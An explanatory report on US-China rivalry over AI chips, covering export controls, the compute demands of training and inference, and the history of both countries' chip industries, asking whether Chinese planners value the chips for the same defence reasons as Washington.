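# US-China competition over AI chips and whether Chinese planners value them for the same defence reasons

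## The question and the background it needs

AI chips are processors built to do the many simultaneous calculations that artificial intelligence requires. American firms, above all Nvidia, design the best ones. Since October 2022 the United States has restricted their sale to China, mainly arguing that they would strengthen China's armed forces, the People's Liberation Army (PLA). China's government has spent heavily on making such chips at home. Both governments clearly value the chips, but it is much less clear whether they value them for the same reasons, and part of the case for the American controls depends on the answer.

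American officials say the chips would go into Chinese weapons. In February 2026 Lieutenant General Joshua Rudd, then President Trump's nominee to lead the National Security Agency and US Cyber Command, agreed in a written answer that "China is aggressively seeking to acquire advanced AI chips" to speed its work on AI-enhanced weapons, according to the Senate Banking Committee's *In Responses to Warren, Trump CYBERCOM and NSA Nominee Warns About China* (2026). Jensen Huang, Nvidia's chief executive, had told CNN the opposite in July 2025. He said China's military would avoid Nvidia's products because "they simply can't rely on it", since Washington could limit the supply, according to Bloomberg Law's *Nvidia's Huang Says China's Military Unlikely to Use US AI Chips* (2025). When the US Commerce Department tightened its chip export controls in November 2026, Chinese foreign ministry spokesperson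 Guo Jiakun called the move economic coercion and said Washington had overstretched the idea of national security, according to the state news agency Xinhua's *U.S. chip export restrictions "typical economic coercion": Chinese foreign ministry* (2026).

All of these speakers have a stake in the issue, and their statements don't settle much. Rudd was answering Elizabeth Warren, a senator who wants tighter controls, and he named China as the seeker without saying who in China he meant. Huang sells the chips, though he has since made a concession. On 3 December 2026 he told senators that he believed smugglers were getting computers with Nvidia chips into China (Mollman, 2026, *Jensen Huang meets Senate scrutiny over AI and national security*). But a smuggled computer can end up in a commercial data centre as easily as in a weapons laboratory. Guo spoke about American motives but not Chinese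 ones.

### What the chips do, and who makes them

The central processor in a laptop works through a varied list of instructions a few at a time. An AI chip is less flexible, but its thousands of small arithmetic units can do the same multiplications and additions on different numbers at once. This design suits AI models such as the large language models behind chatbots. Such a model consists of billions of numbers, called parameters, arranged in grids, and nearly all the work of producing a word is multiplication using those grids.

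Training sets the model's parameters. The model predicts the next token in a text (usually a short word or part of one), and a program measures the error and adjusts the parameters slightly to reduce it. This repeats over trillions of tokens. Running the finished model, called inference, needs only the prediction step and leaves the parameters fixed.

Training a model takes far more computation than producing a single answer with it. By a common rule of thumb, training takes about six operations per parameter per token, and inference about two. Training a model with 70 billion parameters on 15 trillion tokens of text therefore takes 6 × 70 billion × 15 trillion, or roughly 6.3 × 10²⁴ operations. Nvidia's H100, a chip from 2022, performs perhaps 4 × 10¹⁴ operations a second in practice, so the training would take one H100 about 500 years, or 10,000 of them 18 days. A 500-token answer from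 the finished model takes about 7 × 10¹³ operations, which is well under a second of work for one chip, though in practice a few chips share it because the model takes up so much memory.

So an army can use a large model without training it. A civilian company can train the model on thousands of chips, and a headquarters can run it on a handful, which need not be of the same make. Sam Bresnick, a research fellow at Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology, points out that many military computer-vision applications, such as picking out a target in an image, do not necessarily require advanced chips. He nonetheless favours strict controls in *U.S. Semiconductors and China's AI Military Ambitions* (Bresnick, 2026). Inference takes much more computing power when a model serves a great many users, or AI agents that call on it repeatedly while working for hours on one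 task. Compute, the amount of calculation available for training or running models, therefore depends on how many chips a country has as well as how good each one is.

How well a chip can perform depends heavily on its process node, the generation of manufacturing technique used to make it. Nodes have names like "7 nanometre" and "4 nanometre". The numbers once referred to a measurement on the chip and are now little more than labels, but a smaller number still means that more transistors, the tiny switches that do the calculating, fit into the same area and that each uses less energy.

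Nvidia designs its chips and has other companies make them, chiefly TSMC (Taiwan Semiconductor Manufacturing Company). TSMC prints the finest circuit patterns with extreme ultraviolet lithography, which uses light of very short wavelength. Only ASML, a Dutch company, sells the machines for this, and export rules keep them out of China. Huawei, the Chinese telecommunications company, designs the Ascend series of AI chips. Its main manufacturer inside China is SMIC (Semiconductor Manufacturing International Corporation), a partly state-owned firm in Shanghai. SMIC has to use older machines and gets finer lines by printing a single layer in several passes, which is slow and ruins more chips.

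Even the Chinese origin of Huawei's products is in dispute. John Moolenaar, who chairs the House of Representatives' committee on China, wrote in December 2025 that the available evidence suggests Huawei's flagship chip came from Taiwan and South Korea (House Select Committee on the CCP, *Moolenaar: U.S. Winning the AI Race Against Weak Chinese Chip Sector*, 2025). Bresnick cites a reported output of 750,000 of Huawei's newest AI chips for 2026 and puts their combined computing capacity at less than 1 percent of what its American competitors produce. Kyle Chan, a China technology specialist at the Brookings Institution, said on the Brookings podcast *Are the US and China really in an AI "race"?* (2026) that he doubts a single Huawei chip will ever match one of Nvidia's, but expects Huawei to make up some of the difference by connecting more chips together.

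Chinese buyers can thus choose between better foreign chips, whose supply Washington controls, and weaker domestic ones, which are scarce. A planner's preference between the two is a fair clue to what the planner wants chips for.

### Who does the planning

"Chinese planners" here means people in several institutions, because no single office in China decides what AI chips are for. The party leadership under Xi Jinping sets the broad aims. The Central Military Commission, which Xi also chairs, commands the PLA and oversees its weapons purchases. On the civilian side, the National Development and Reform Commission drafts the five-year plans, while the Ministry of Industry and Information Technology oversees electronics and, through a subordinate agency, the defence industry. State-owned defence firms such as China Electronics Technology Group, a maker of radar and military electronics, build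 the equipment the military wants.

There is no reason to expect Chinese military and industry planners to agree about foreign chips. An officer who needs a working target-recognition system by next year has reason to want the best chip on the market, while an industry official with ten years to build up Chinese suppliers has reason to keep that chip out. Bresnick thinks the government is deliberately hedging, investing in domestic capacity while Chinese companies hold on to foreign technology for as long as they can.

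Those companies, including Alibaba, ByteDance and the AI developer DeepSeek, are customers more than planners, but the distinction is not sharp. Under China's policy of military-civil fusion, the military uses technology from civilian firms and universities, and they use military technology in turn. A senior State Department official told Reuters in June 2025 that DeepSeek had "willingly provided" support to China's military and intelligence operations (Taipei Times, 2025).

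The American side is also divided. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), part of the Commerce Department, writes and enforces the export controls, but its announcement of the November 2026 rule, *BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology* (2026), credits the Treasury and the National Security Council with the drafting. The announcement commits the government both to spreading American technology around the world and to keeping sensitive technology from uses that threaten national security. Members of Congress in both parties have generally pushed for stricter controls.

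### Four reasons to want a chip

The simplest reason is that armed forces and weapons laboratories use the chips for their own work, such as simulating warheads or sifting satellite data. Warren had this military use in mind at the Senate hearing of 3 December 2026 when she said that no American she had met would "let the Chinese military use America's own AI technology against us".

At the same hearing the committee's chairman, Tim Scott, made a broader argument about a general lead in AI. "There will be a winner in the race to control machine intelligence", he said (Hendrix, 2026, *Transcript of Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang's Testimony Before the Senate Banking Committee*). On this reasoning, the country with the most capable AI can expect a broad military advantage, even if its soldiers never use the chips that trained it. Many American complaints about military use also fit this argument.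 According to the House Select Committee on the CCP's *Moolenaar: Nvidia Products Used by DeepSeek, People's Liberation Army* (2026), Moolenaar wrote to the commerce secretary in January 2026 that Nvidia had given technical support to a DeepSeek model which the PLA then integrated into its systems. In that case a civilian developer used the chips and the PLA used the resulting model.

Another reason to value chips is secure supply. A country that makes its own chips cannot be cut off, or spied on, by a rival supplier. This can also be a defence reason, since a supplier is most likely to stop delivering during a war, but it makes a chip's origin matter more than its speed. The last reason is economic strength. Chips raise productivity and growth, which military power depends on in the long run.

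Serious planners in either capital would probably accept all four reasons. David Feith, a former American official, told the Senate in June 2026 that export controls preserve technological, economic and national-security advantages together (Feith (2026), in *Testimony before the U.S. Senate Committee on Banking, Housing, and Urban Affairs*). China's commerce ministry, objecting to the November rule, promised to defend the country's "sovereignty, security and development interests", which covers nearly as much (Global Times (2026), *China strongly opposes US restrictions on remote access to advanced semiconductors*). Since the two lists clearly overlap, the useful question is how much weight planners give each reason, which shows when the reasons conflict. Offered a good American chip, a planner who cares most about military use or the lead in AI should buy it. One who cares most about secure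 supply should refuse or ration it and accept slower progress. One who cares most about economic strength could go either way, depending on whether they are thinking of the firms that use chips or the firms that make them.

How planners weigh these reasons also matters for export controls. If direct military use comes first, the controls have the right target but are hard to enforce, because a weapons laboratory may need only a few hundred chips, which smugglers can carry. If the general lead comes first, quantity matters most, and controls can still achieve much of their purpose even if some chips get through. If secure supply comes first, selling chips to China will not keep it dependent for long.

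There is more disagreement about whether withholding the chips strengthens China's drive for self-sufficiency. R. David Edelman, a former White House technology official who appeared alongside Chan, wonders if American restrictions gave China's economic nationalists a victory they would not otherwise have won. Bresnick doubts that stricter controls would now add much to that drive, since Beijing already knows that Washington could cut it off at any time. Both could be right, since Edelman is talking about past restrictions and Bresnick about new ones.

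The motive for buying chips also does not determine their effects. A company may buy them purely to make money and still train a model that the PLA later adopts. Evidence that Chinese planners put secure supply first would therefore not refute the whole American case. It would count more strongly against predictions about how Beijing will behave, including the prediction that it will take whatever chips it can get.

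### Reading a rival's reasons

Mirror-imaging is intelligence analysts' term for wrongly assuming that a rival reasons as you do. Huang's argument may be an example. He expects the PLA to avoid American technology just as American forces avoid Chinese products, according to Tom's Hardware's *Jensen Huang says China's military will avoid U.S. AI tech*. He could be right, but the comparison is weak support for his conclusion. American forces lose almost nothing by refusing Chinese chips, because the best chips are American, while the PLA would have to settle for worse chips if it refused American ones.

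Officials in Washington can make the mistake too. Chan thinks Chinese leaders care more about getting AI into factories, hospitals and government offices than about building artificial general intelligence (AGI), AI that matches people across most mental tasks. But many Americans in the field expect AGI to be a decisive prize, and they may assume that Beijing wants chips in order to win it. Beijing can misread Washington in the same way. It has used its own export controls on rare earths, metals that many electronic products need, to put pressure on Washington, so it may be quick to see the American controls as leverage too.

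Answering the question requires evidence from the Chinese side, which comes in four main kinds. PLA officers and military academics publish a good deal about what AI should do in war, but they are often arguing for a policy or a budget and do not speak for the commanders who decide. State plans and spending carry more authority, though a plan that lists a dozen technologies as vital gives little indication of which purpose comes first. Purchasing records are closer to behaviour. The PLA publishes tenders (requests for suppliers to bid), some of which specify American chips, but the most secret purchases never appear and a tender does not prove a delivery. The fourth kind is Beijing's choice whether to accept American chips when they were on offer in 2025 and 2026. A refusal can be a sign of fear about supply, but it can also be a bargaining move or a favour to Huawei.

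## Military beginnings and the turn to civilian markets, 1950s to 2013

The chip industries of the United States and China both began by supplying weapons programmes, and civilian buyers later became far more important than the armed forces. That shift took about a decade in the United States and closer to three in China, where leaders went on treating chips as a defence supply long after most customers were civilian.

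### Missiles, spacecraft and the first American chips

Bell Labs invented the transistor in 1947 while looking for better telephone switches, but the American armed forces had an urgent use for it. Their radios and radars ran on vacuum tubes, which were bulky and broke easily. A 1952 study found that tube problems kept 60 percent of the Navy's electronic equipment from working satisfactorily. In the later 1950s the services paid about twice as much as private customers for semiconductor devices, according to *Anteing Up* (Slomovic, 1988), a history of the US government's role in the industry.

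An integrated circuit, or chip, combines several transistors and their connections in one piece of semiconductor. Jack Kilby of Texas Instruments built the first in 1958, without government money but apparently with military buyers in mind. Commercial buyers were wary of chips, and IBM decided against using them in its new 360 computers. Two government orders brought the chip into large-scale production. In 1962 NASA announced that the Apollo guidance computer would use chips, and the Air Force soon chose them for the guidance system of Minuteman II, a nuclear missile. Chips were small and light, with fewer connections that could fail. The Apollo computer used 200,000 of them at $20 to $30 each, and by 1965 the Minuteman program had become an even bigger customer, according to the Computer History Museum's *1962*.

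The federal government bought all of the $4 million worth of integrated circuits that American firms shipped in 1962. It bought 72 percent of a $79 million market in 1965 and 37 percent of a $312 million market in 1968. Its purchases grew almost thirtyfold over those six years, but civilian demand grew even faster, so the government's share fell. The military and aerospace share of all American semiconductor sales dropped from 50 percent in 1960 to 10 percent in 1979.

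Slomovic cites a 1977 Massachusetts Institute of Technology study that concluded that defence-funded research had directly produced almost none of the major inventions. The armed forces mattered mostly as a customer. They paid high prices for early, unreliable products, and their large orders gave manufacturers the practice they needed to make chips cheaply.

In the 1970s chips became more important to the Pentagon's strategy. The Soviet Union and its allies had many more tanks in Europe than NATO did, and the American lead in nuclear weapons had disappeared. Harold Brown, who became defence secretary in 1977, and William Perry, his head of research, planned to offset Soviet numbers with precision. Airborne sensors would find armoured columns far behind the front, and guided weapons would hit them. A weapon that corrects its own course needs a computer small and tough enough to fly inside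 it, so the plan relied on the United States staying ahead of the Soviet Union in electronics.

By then, though, commercial chipmakers were losing interest in military work. The armed forces ordered small, unpredictable quantities of parts that had to survive heat and radiation, and they wanted the same parts for the whole life of a weapon. In 1979 the Pentagon started its own programme for very high-speed integrated circuits. The programme's cost rose from about $200 million to nearly $1 billion. The chips worked, but by 1988 only one system, the F-111D aircraft, was receiving them, because weapons programme managers did not want to risk untried parts.

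The Pentagon also restricted commercial use of the new technology so that the Soviets could not copy it. The contractors objected that Japanese firms would win the much larger civilian market in the meantime. Nvidia and its critics are having much the same argument today, with China in place of both the Soviet Union and Japan.

### The Chinese industry under Mao

China's State Council made semiconductors a priority in its science plan for 1956 to 1967, and Chinese researchers produced their first integrated circuit in 1965, seven years after Jack Kilby built his. According to VerWey's *Chinese Semiconductor Industrial Policy* (2019), China was by then well ahead of Taiwan and South Korea and at least level with Japan.

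China's early chip industry was a defence industry. *From Military Dominance to Military-Civil Fusion*, a study from the Stockholm research institute ISDP, reports that state planners allocated the money, state institutes and factories did the work, and the PLA used the results in radar, communications and missiles. China had little choice but to rely on itself, because Western governments had an embargo in place and the split with Moscow around 1960 left it without a friendly supplier.

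CIA analysts came to a similar view in *China* (1972), a memorandum on Chinese computers. They judged that the strategic weapons programme was probably China's most urgent reason for trying to build faster computers, which saved time in designing nuclear warheads and missiles and in calculating orbits. Civilian users relied more on imports. Over the previous eight years China had bought some 50 foreign computers for about $20 million, mostly for handling data, and most of the computers controlling its industrial plants came from Japan and Western Europe. Broadly, China used its own computers for weapons work and imported ones where losing the supply would matter less.

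The CIA expected Chinese plants to make no more than 70 computers in 1972, while American firms had made over 20,000 the year before. Chinese factories could still produce integrated circuits only on a laboratory scale, and the most complex circuit in China's most advanced prototype had five transistors. These figures are hard to reconcile with the claim in the South China Morning Post's *How China is still paying the price for squandering its chance* that China was so close to the United States in the 1960s that it could have gone on to lead the industry.

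The main problem was manufacturing. State laboratories did the research and separate state factories handled production, rarely in the same location, so it was hard to get new designs manufactured. The Cultural Revolution then interrupted most of the work. During the same years, according to a later CIA assessment, the government spent heavily to move defence and heavy industry from the coast to remote valleys and caves, where the plants would be safer in a war.

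### Deng Xiaoping puts the economy first

Deng, who became China's paramount leader in 1978, judged that a major war was unlikely for a long time. He cut the PLA from more than six million soldiers in 1979 to 3.2 million in 1987 and put the economy ahead of weapons. Defence orders shrank, many defence factories switched to civilian goods, and civilian demand for chips gradually overtook military demand. Computers also shifted to civilian work. According to the CIA's *Putting Computers to Work in China*, their main jobs for much of a decade were large calculations, such as those for seismic data in the energy sector, the national census and weather forecasts.

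Deng's officials also gave up trying to invent everything at home. By 1985 state factories had imported 24 second-hand production lines for 1.3 billion yuan. Only one of the factories, No. 742 in Wuxi, met its production targets. An American researcher who visited a Shanghai plant in the mid-1980s found that its chips were 10 to 15 years out of date and that at most 40 percent of them worked.

The 863 programme began in the same period, after four senior scientists wrote to Deng in March 1986. They warned that China would fall behind as the United States pursued its Strategic Defense Initiative, a planned missile shield, and Western Europe organised its own research drive. Deng agreed, and the programme took its name from the year and month of the letter. Beijing set aside about 10 billion yuan over 15 years for biotechnology, space, lasers, automation, energy, new materials and information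 technology. The scientists' original concern was military, but most of these fields were also useful to industry. The results for chips were modest. The programme helped pay for research and for designs such as the 2002 Loongson processor, which never came close to competing with Intel's.

### What Chinese strategists learned from the Gulf War

In early 1991 an American-led coalition drove Iraq's army out of Kuwait after six weeks of bombing and about 100 hours of ground fighting. Iraq had one of the largest armies in the world, and much of its equipment was Soviet or Chinese, so PLA officers could easily imagine their own forces in its place.

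Within days of the Gulf War ceasefire, the Central Military Commission ordered an army-wide study of the war. The commission's leaders concluded that advanced technology was becoming decisive, that China was most likely to face a short regional war of this kind, and that it was badly unprepared for one. Jiang Zemin, then party leader and chairman of the commission, admitted in June 1991 that Chinese weapons lagged far behind and that in some areas the gap was growing. A new strategy was delayed until January 1993 because the killings around Tiananmen Square in 1989 had split the party leadership. Under that strategy, the PLA was to prepare for local wars under high-technology conditions, above all over Taiwan.

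The Kosovo war of 1999 and the invasion of Iraq in 2003 gave Chinese officers a narrower idea of which technology mattered. They decided that it was information technology. In informatized warfare, the PLA's term, forces use networks to share what their sensors detect, so that a commander can find a target and direct a missile to it before the enemy reacts. You (2004), in *China's Emerging National Defense Strategy*, dates the change to 2002, while Jiang set it out formally to the commission in June 2004. (Intelligentized warfare, in which AI takes over some of this work, came later.)

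This doctrine gave the PLA a strong reason to want chips, though not necessarily the newest ones. The F-22 fighter, the most advanced American aircraft of the time, relied on an Intel processor with features 0.8 micron (800 nanometres) wide. *Export Controls* (2002), a report by the US Congress's audit office, the GAO, found that factories in China could already make chips at least four generations more advanced than that. Defence experts told the GAO that China's weapons builders had more trouble making complex systems work together than obtaining components. In 2002, better engineers would probably have helped the PLA catch up with the Americans more than faster processors would.

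### Sanctions, CoCom and Wassenaar

In 1949 the United States and its allies set up the Coordinating Committee for Multilateral Export Controls, or CoCom, to keep militarily useful technology from communist countries. Its members relaxed the rules for China in the 1980s, when the United States saw China as a partner against the Soviet Union. After the Tiananmen killings, the United States and Western Europe stopped selling China arms. Chinese leaders had spent a decade opening up to foreign suppliers, and they now had fresh proof that those suppliers could stop selling to them for political reasons. ISDP traces China's renewed interest in self-reliance to these sanctions.

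Wei Shaojun, a vice chairman of China's semiconductor association, puts the return to self-reliance ten years later, in 1999, when NATO aircraft bombed the Chinese embassy in Belgrade. In his account in Caixin's *China's Chip Strategy for the AI Era* (2025), the industry relied increasingly on imports after 1979, and domestic research had withered by about 2000. The two accounts are compatible if leaders wanted independence from 1989 onward while factories and their customers kept buying abroad because foreign products were better.

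Meanwhile, export controls were loosening. CoCom closed in 1994, and the Wassenaar Arrangement, a voluntary forum of 33 countries, followed in 1996. Its members promised to scrutinise sensitive exports and tell one another about some of them, but no member could veto another's sale. The GAO found that the United States was the only member worried about China's purchases of chipmaking equipment. In May 1998 the US government, fearing military use, blocked the American firm Emcore from selling a machine for making specialised chips to a research institute in Hebei, but a German company sold the institute an equivalent machine.

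American officials told the GAO that in practice they tried to keep China at least two generations, or three to four years, behind the best chipmaking technology. The Commerce, Defense and State departments denied that this was policy, and the government approved most licences anyway. In 1986 the smallest features on chips made in China measured 5 microns, against 1 micron in the United States. By 2001 they measured 0.18 microns in China and 0.13 in the United States, and China's lag had shrunk from between seven and ten years to two years or less.

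The export regime did little to deny China technology in these years. It did remind Chinese planners that their country's access depended on another government's permission, and that dependence may have mattered more to them than any technology China was denied. According to the GAO's *Export Controls* (2008), Washington still required licences for sales of chipmaking equipment to China.

### State projects and a demanding military customer

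Beijing's first big attempt to build a modern chip company was Project 908, part of the five-year plan for 1991 to 1995. The government gave 2 billion yuan, about $377 million by VerWey's conversion, to Huajing, the company that ran the Wuxi factory, and arranged for it to learn from the American firm Lucent. The project took eight years to go from idea to production, and by then its chips were obsolete.

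Project 909 followed in the plan for 1996 to 2000, with a budget of roughly 10 billion yuan. It aimed to create an internationally competitive company with Chinese designs and engineers. The chosen firm, Huahong, started production on time by partnering with NEC of Japan, which copied the layout of one of its own factories and staffed the new one mainly with Japanese engineers. Chinese engineers learned less from the partnership than planners had hoped. Huahong made memory chips, and it lost 700 million yuan in a single year when the world price collapsed.

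SMIC, the most successful company, did not come out of either project. A Taiwanese veteran of Texas Instruments founded it in Shanghai in 2000 with foreign capital. It recruited ethnic Chinese engineers from the United States, Taiwan and Singapore, and Beijing helped with tax breaks and loans from state banks. VerWey puts SMIC only one to two years behind the industry's leaders.

The government tried again in its science plan for 2006 to 2020, with a special project for core electronic devices, high-end general-purpose chips and basic software. The project was meant to replace the foreign processors and operating systems in Chinese computers. Chinese press reports put the central government's funding at about 33 billion yuan and the total, including local and company money, at over 100 billion. By 2013 the project had helped produce processors for a few state supercomputers, but hardly any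 that ordinary customers wanted to buy. Chinese-made chips met only 13.5 percent of the country's demand that year, according to Caixin.

The armed forces now depended on the civilian industry more than it depended on them. ISDP describes the military changing from a patron into an increasingly demanding customer. Official policy in the 2000s was to build a civilian sector able to meet the PLA's needs, according to *China's Defense Industry on the Path of Reform*, a study for the USCC, a US congressional commission. The later policy of military-civil fusion grew out of this idea. Shanghai Fudan Microelectronics, an early supplier with ties to Fudan University, earned about half its revenue from PLA work in the early 2000s. In 2002 it used PLA money to bring out a processor similar to a 1985 Intel model.

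If the PLA had cared only about performance, it would have bought the Intel chip. It often imported foreign parts, but an industry insider said in 2005 that it would not buy a certain kind of signal-processing chip from Texas Instruments because it feared hidden backdoors that could disable its systems. It used Chinese versions instead. As late as 2009, Chinese defence plants were making military chips with features of 0.25 to 0.5 micron, a standard that American factories had reached by 1997.

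### The two countries' reasons in 2013

AI chips were not yet an issue between the two governments in 2013. Researchers had shown only a year earlier how well Nvidia's graphics processors could train an image-recognition model. But each country already had established reasons for caring about chips in general.

Washington's main defence concern was direct military use. Under American rules as of 2002, licensing officers were to approve sales to China unless an item would contribute directly and significantly to a few kinds of military activity, such as anti-submarine warfare or intelligence gathering. The unofficial two-generation margin was a vaguer attempt to keep a general lead, and it was usually outweighed by the wish to sell to a huge market.

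Beijing wanted chips for its weapons too, but it also wanted the growth that a chip industry would bring and had a strong interest in secure supply. In 2002, Defense Department experts told the GAO that domestic factories would give China a source of military chips less vulnerable to foreign disruption in a long war. American planners had little reason to worry about supply in 2013, since American and allied companies controlled most of it.

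American planners had also worried about supply when Japanese firms were taking over the memory-chip market. In 1987, a Pentagon advisory board warned that American forces would soon depend on foreign suppliers for advanced chips, and the US government later helped fund Sematech, a research consortium of American chipmakers. This suggests that China's concern with supply came largely from being behind, rather than from a peculiarly Chinese view of technology.

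The concern did not stop the PLA from buying American processors either. The PLA's National University of Defense Technology built Tianhe-2, the world's fastest supercomputer in June 2013, with tens of thousands of Intel processors. China had its own processors by then, but they were slower, and the US government had not yet objected to the sale.

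## Dependence on foreign chips becomes a security problem for Beijing, 2014 to 2021

In June 2013, the month Tianhe-2 became the world's fastest supercomputer, newspapers began publishing secret documents from Edward Snowden, a former contractor for the US National Security Agency (NSA). Chinese leaders already disliked depending on foreign chips. Over the next eight years they came to see that dependence as a threat to national security, at first mainly because suppliers might tamper with their products, and later because Washington began cutting off customers.

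### Snowden and the fear of foreign equipment

The documents described American surveillance around the world, some of it with help from American technology companies. They also indicated that the NSA had been breaking into servers at Huawei's headquarters since 2009. People's Daily, the Communist Party's newspaper, accused the agency of attacking Chinese networks for 15 years and said it had succeeded partly because of American superiority in hardware and operating systems, according to Barrett (2015) in *China's "Server Sinification" Campaign for Import Substitution*.

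Beijing concentrated on removing foreign equipment from sensitive places, since nobody had cut off China's supplies. China Unicom, a state-owned telephone company, soon began replacing important Cisco routers with Chinese ones, according to the South China Morning Post's *Snowden effect changes US-China dynamic on cybersecurity*. In May 2014 the United States charged five alleged Chinese military officers with hacking American companies. The same month, the Chinese government's central purchasing office banned Windows 8, and a Chinese newspaper reported that the central bank and the finance ministry were encouraging banks to give up IBM servers. The Diplomat (2014) reported that by December the goal was to have domestic technology in banks, state-owned companies, important government agencies and the military.

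An unnamed executive at a Western technology firm, quoted in Fortune's *China drops Apple, Cisco & Intel for state purchases* (2015), called the security concerns a pretext for building up Chinese companies. Some evidence supports this view. Barrett dates the campaign against foreign servers to 2009 and concludes that the spying disputes sped it up rather than started it. In August 2014 Inspur, the Chinese company best placed to replace IBM, agreed to use IBM's Power8 chips in its machines, which would not have removed any American backdoors in the chips.

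The fear predated Snowden's disclosures, as the PLA had already avoided a Texas Instruments chip on the same grounds by 2005. The Macau Daily Times reported in December 2014 that foreign suppliers might not be replaced if they shared their core technology or let Chinese inspectors examine their products. Security officials could have wanted that condition so they could look for backdoors, and industry officials so they could learn how the products worked.

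### The 2014 guidelines and the national fund

In June 2014 the State Council, China's cabinet, issued national guidelines for the chip industry. The guidelines set up a leading group of senior officials to steer the industry and a national investment fund to finance it, according to China Daily's *China announces measures to boost IC industry* (2014).

By 2014, the official reasons for wanting chips had also changed to include secure supply alongside economic strength. In 2011 the State Council had described chips and software as a foundation for the economy and for spreading information technology through society. The 2014 guidelines said that the chip industry "supports economic and social development and safeguards national security". *Chips for China I* (2022), from DigiChina, a Stanford University project that translates and analyses Chinese technology policy, traces the security language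 to September 2013, when Vice Premier Ma Kai linked chips to "national information security". A People's Daily article on the guidelines said that the industry was still too weak to support either information security or national defence, and that this might be its last window of opportunity.

The fund raised $21 billion in its first phase, with the finance ministry and the state-owned China Development Bank as its main backers, according to the Foreign Policy Research Institute's *China's Defiant Chip Strategy*. Its shareholders included China Electronics Technology Group, a defence firm that makes radar, according to the data company Sayari. That stake is weak evidence that the military directed the money. In 2015 the government's Made in China 2025 plan added targets of 40 percent self-sufficiency in chips by 2020 and 70 percent by 2025. The industry missed the 2020 target.

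*China's Evolving Semiconductor Strategy* (Goodrich, 2024) reports that China also tried to buy several leading Western chip companies. Xi Jinping had already expressed doubts about that approach. In March 2013 he told a gathering of scientists that "core technologies, especially national defense technologies, cannot be bought with money", as translated in Strider's *Lost in Translation*. He said foreigners had been happy to sell to China when it was weak but were afraid of making a developed China stronger. He was arguing that China needed a secure supply of technology, and that defence technology was the hardest to buy abroad. In the summer of 2013 he called for great efforts in areas where "our necks can be choked" and said the same was true for the military, according to Chinascope.

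### Supercomputers and the 2015 listing

The US government first acted against China's supercomputers. In August 2014 the Commerce Department told Intel it needed a licence to ship processors for some Chinese supercomputing projects, and turned down its application, according to CIO's *US blocks Intel from selling Xeon chips to Chinese supercomputer projects*. In February 2015 BIS added the PLA's National University of Defense Technology and three national supercomputing centres to the Entity List, a list of foreign organisations that may receive controlled American goods only under licence.

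The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Addition of Certain Persons to the Entity List* (2015) listed four Chinese organisations because Tianhe-2 and an earlier machine, Tianhe-1A, "are believed to be used in nuclear explosive activities". The concern was direct military use, although the notice gave no evidence for this belief. BIS said it would review licence applications for the four organisations case by case, but would apply a presumption of denial to the Pakistani and Emirati names in the same notice.

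State media presented the decision as a warning about American suppliers. China Daily (2015) carried a prediction that customers would see them as less reliable. In *Speech at the Work Conference for Cybersecurity and Informatization*, Xi (2016) said that having core technology "controlled by others is our greatest hidden danger". He compared an internet company that depends on foreign components to a house built on someone else's foundation. His concern was again secure supply, but he did not argue for complete self-sufficiency, and he rejected the view that China should shut itself off and start afresh. He wanted officials to sort technologies into those China could import if they were "secure and controllable", those it could import and improve on, those it could develop with foreigners and those it had to develop alone.

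In June 2016 China unveiled Sunway TaihuLight, a supercomputer about three times as fast as Tianhe-2. It used 40,960 Chinese-designed processors, and the institute behind it belonged to the PLA. Feldman (2016), in *China Tops Supercomputer Rankings with New 93-Petaflop Machine*, thinks the American ban 16 months earlier probably made no difference to TaihuLight's schedule, because the machine was already going to use the new Chinese chips. An earlier machine in the series had run on Chinese processors in 2011. Feldman credits the ban with prompting a more concerted national effort to make such chips. The ban also seems to have prevented an upgrade that would have taken Tianhe-2 past 100 petaflops, or 100 million billion operations a second, well before TaihuLight appeared.

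TaihuLight had less memory than a Japanese machine about a tenth as fast, which limited the problems it could handle well. A state laboratory can accept such a chip and rewrite its programs to suit it, but a company selling phones and network equipment worldwide has much less room to compromise.

### ZTE in 2018

ZTE, a telecommunications company in Shenzhen, relied on American components for its network equipment and on American chips and Google's Android system for its cheap smartphones. In 2017 it settled an American case over illegal sales to Iran and North Korea. On 15 April 2018 the Commerce Department banned it from receiving American goods, software and technology until March 2025, according to Covington's *Department of Commerce Activates Denial Order Against Chinese Telecommunications Company ZTE* (2018). The U.S. Department of Commerce's *Order Activating Denial Order* shows that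 the department acted because it had concluded that ZTE made false statements in letters about how it was disciplining the employees involved, a reason unrelated to Chinese weapons.

ZTE said the ban threatened its survival. On 9 May it announced that its "major operating activities" had ceased, as Kelvin Chan reported in *China's ZTE stops major operations following US export ban* (2018). Chinese officials protested during trade talks, and President Trump's administration lifted the ban in July after ZTE agreed to a $1 billion fine and new management. That probably did little to reassure Beijing, since the US government could still cut off a company's supplies.

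Five days after the ban, Xi gave a scheduled speech to a conference on cybersecurity and information technology, attended by all seven members of the party's top leadership body. He called core technologies "important instruments of the state", a phrase that could fit any of the four reasons for wanting chips. He was more specific when he told officials to understand the links between "productivity and fighting capability, the market and the battlefield", which combines economic strength with direct military use, according to DigiChina's *Xi Jinping's April 20 Speech* (2018). DigiChina's *Xi Jinping Puts 'Indigenous Innovation' and 'Core Technologies' at the Center* (2018) reports that he then visited semiconductor and fibre-optic businesses in Wuhan, where he called for self-reliance and praised what China had achieved in isolation during the Cold War.

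On 28 May 2018, while ZTE was still under the ban, Xi told Chinese scientists that the country could not count on buying core technologies when it needed them. He said China could guarantee "national economic security, national defense security, and other securities" only by controlling those technologies, and he named high-end chips as one of several bottlenecks. The party published the speech three years later, and it appears in English as *Strive to Become the World's Primary Center for Science* (Xi 2021). It is hard to say from the speech whether he wanted chips for defence or for independence, because in his account China needed independence to be sure of defending itself.

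### Huawei in 2019 and 2020

Huawei was larger than ZTE and better prepared, since it designed many of its own chips. In May 2019 the Commerce Department put it on the Entity List, citing alleged violations of sanctions on Iran. Huawei lost access to many American components and to Google's services for new phones, but TSMC could still make its chips in Taiwan. In May 2020 the department began requiring licences for chips that foreign factories made to Huawei's designs with American equipment or software. It widened the requirement in August, and TSMC stopped supplying Huawei in September.

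This affected AI directly because TSMC had been making Huawei's first powerful AI chip, the Ascend 910, on its 7-nanometre process. SMIC was the obvious Chinese alternative, but it could not yet match that process in volume. In December 2020 the United States put SMIC on the Entity List as well, mainly citing its links to the Chinese military. By then, Washington was using the military argument against chip manufacturers as well as their customers.

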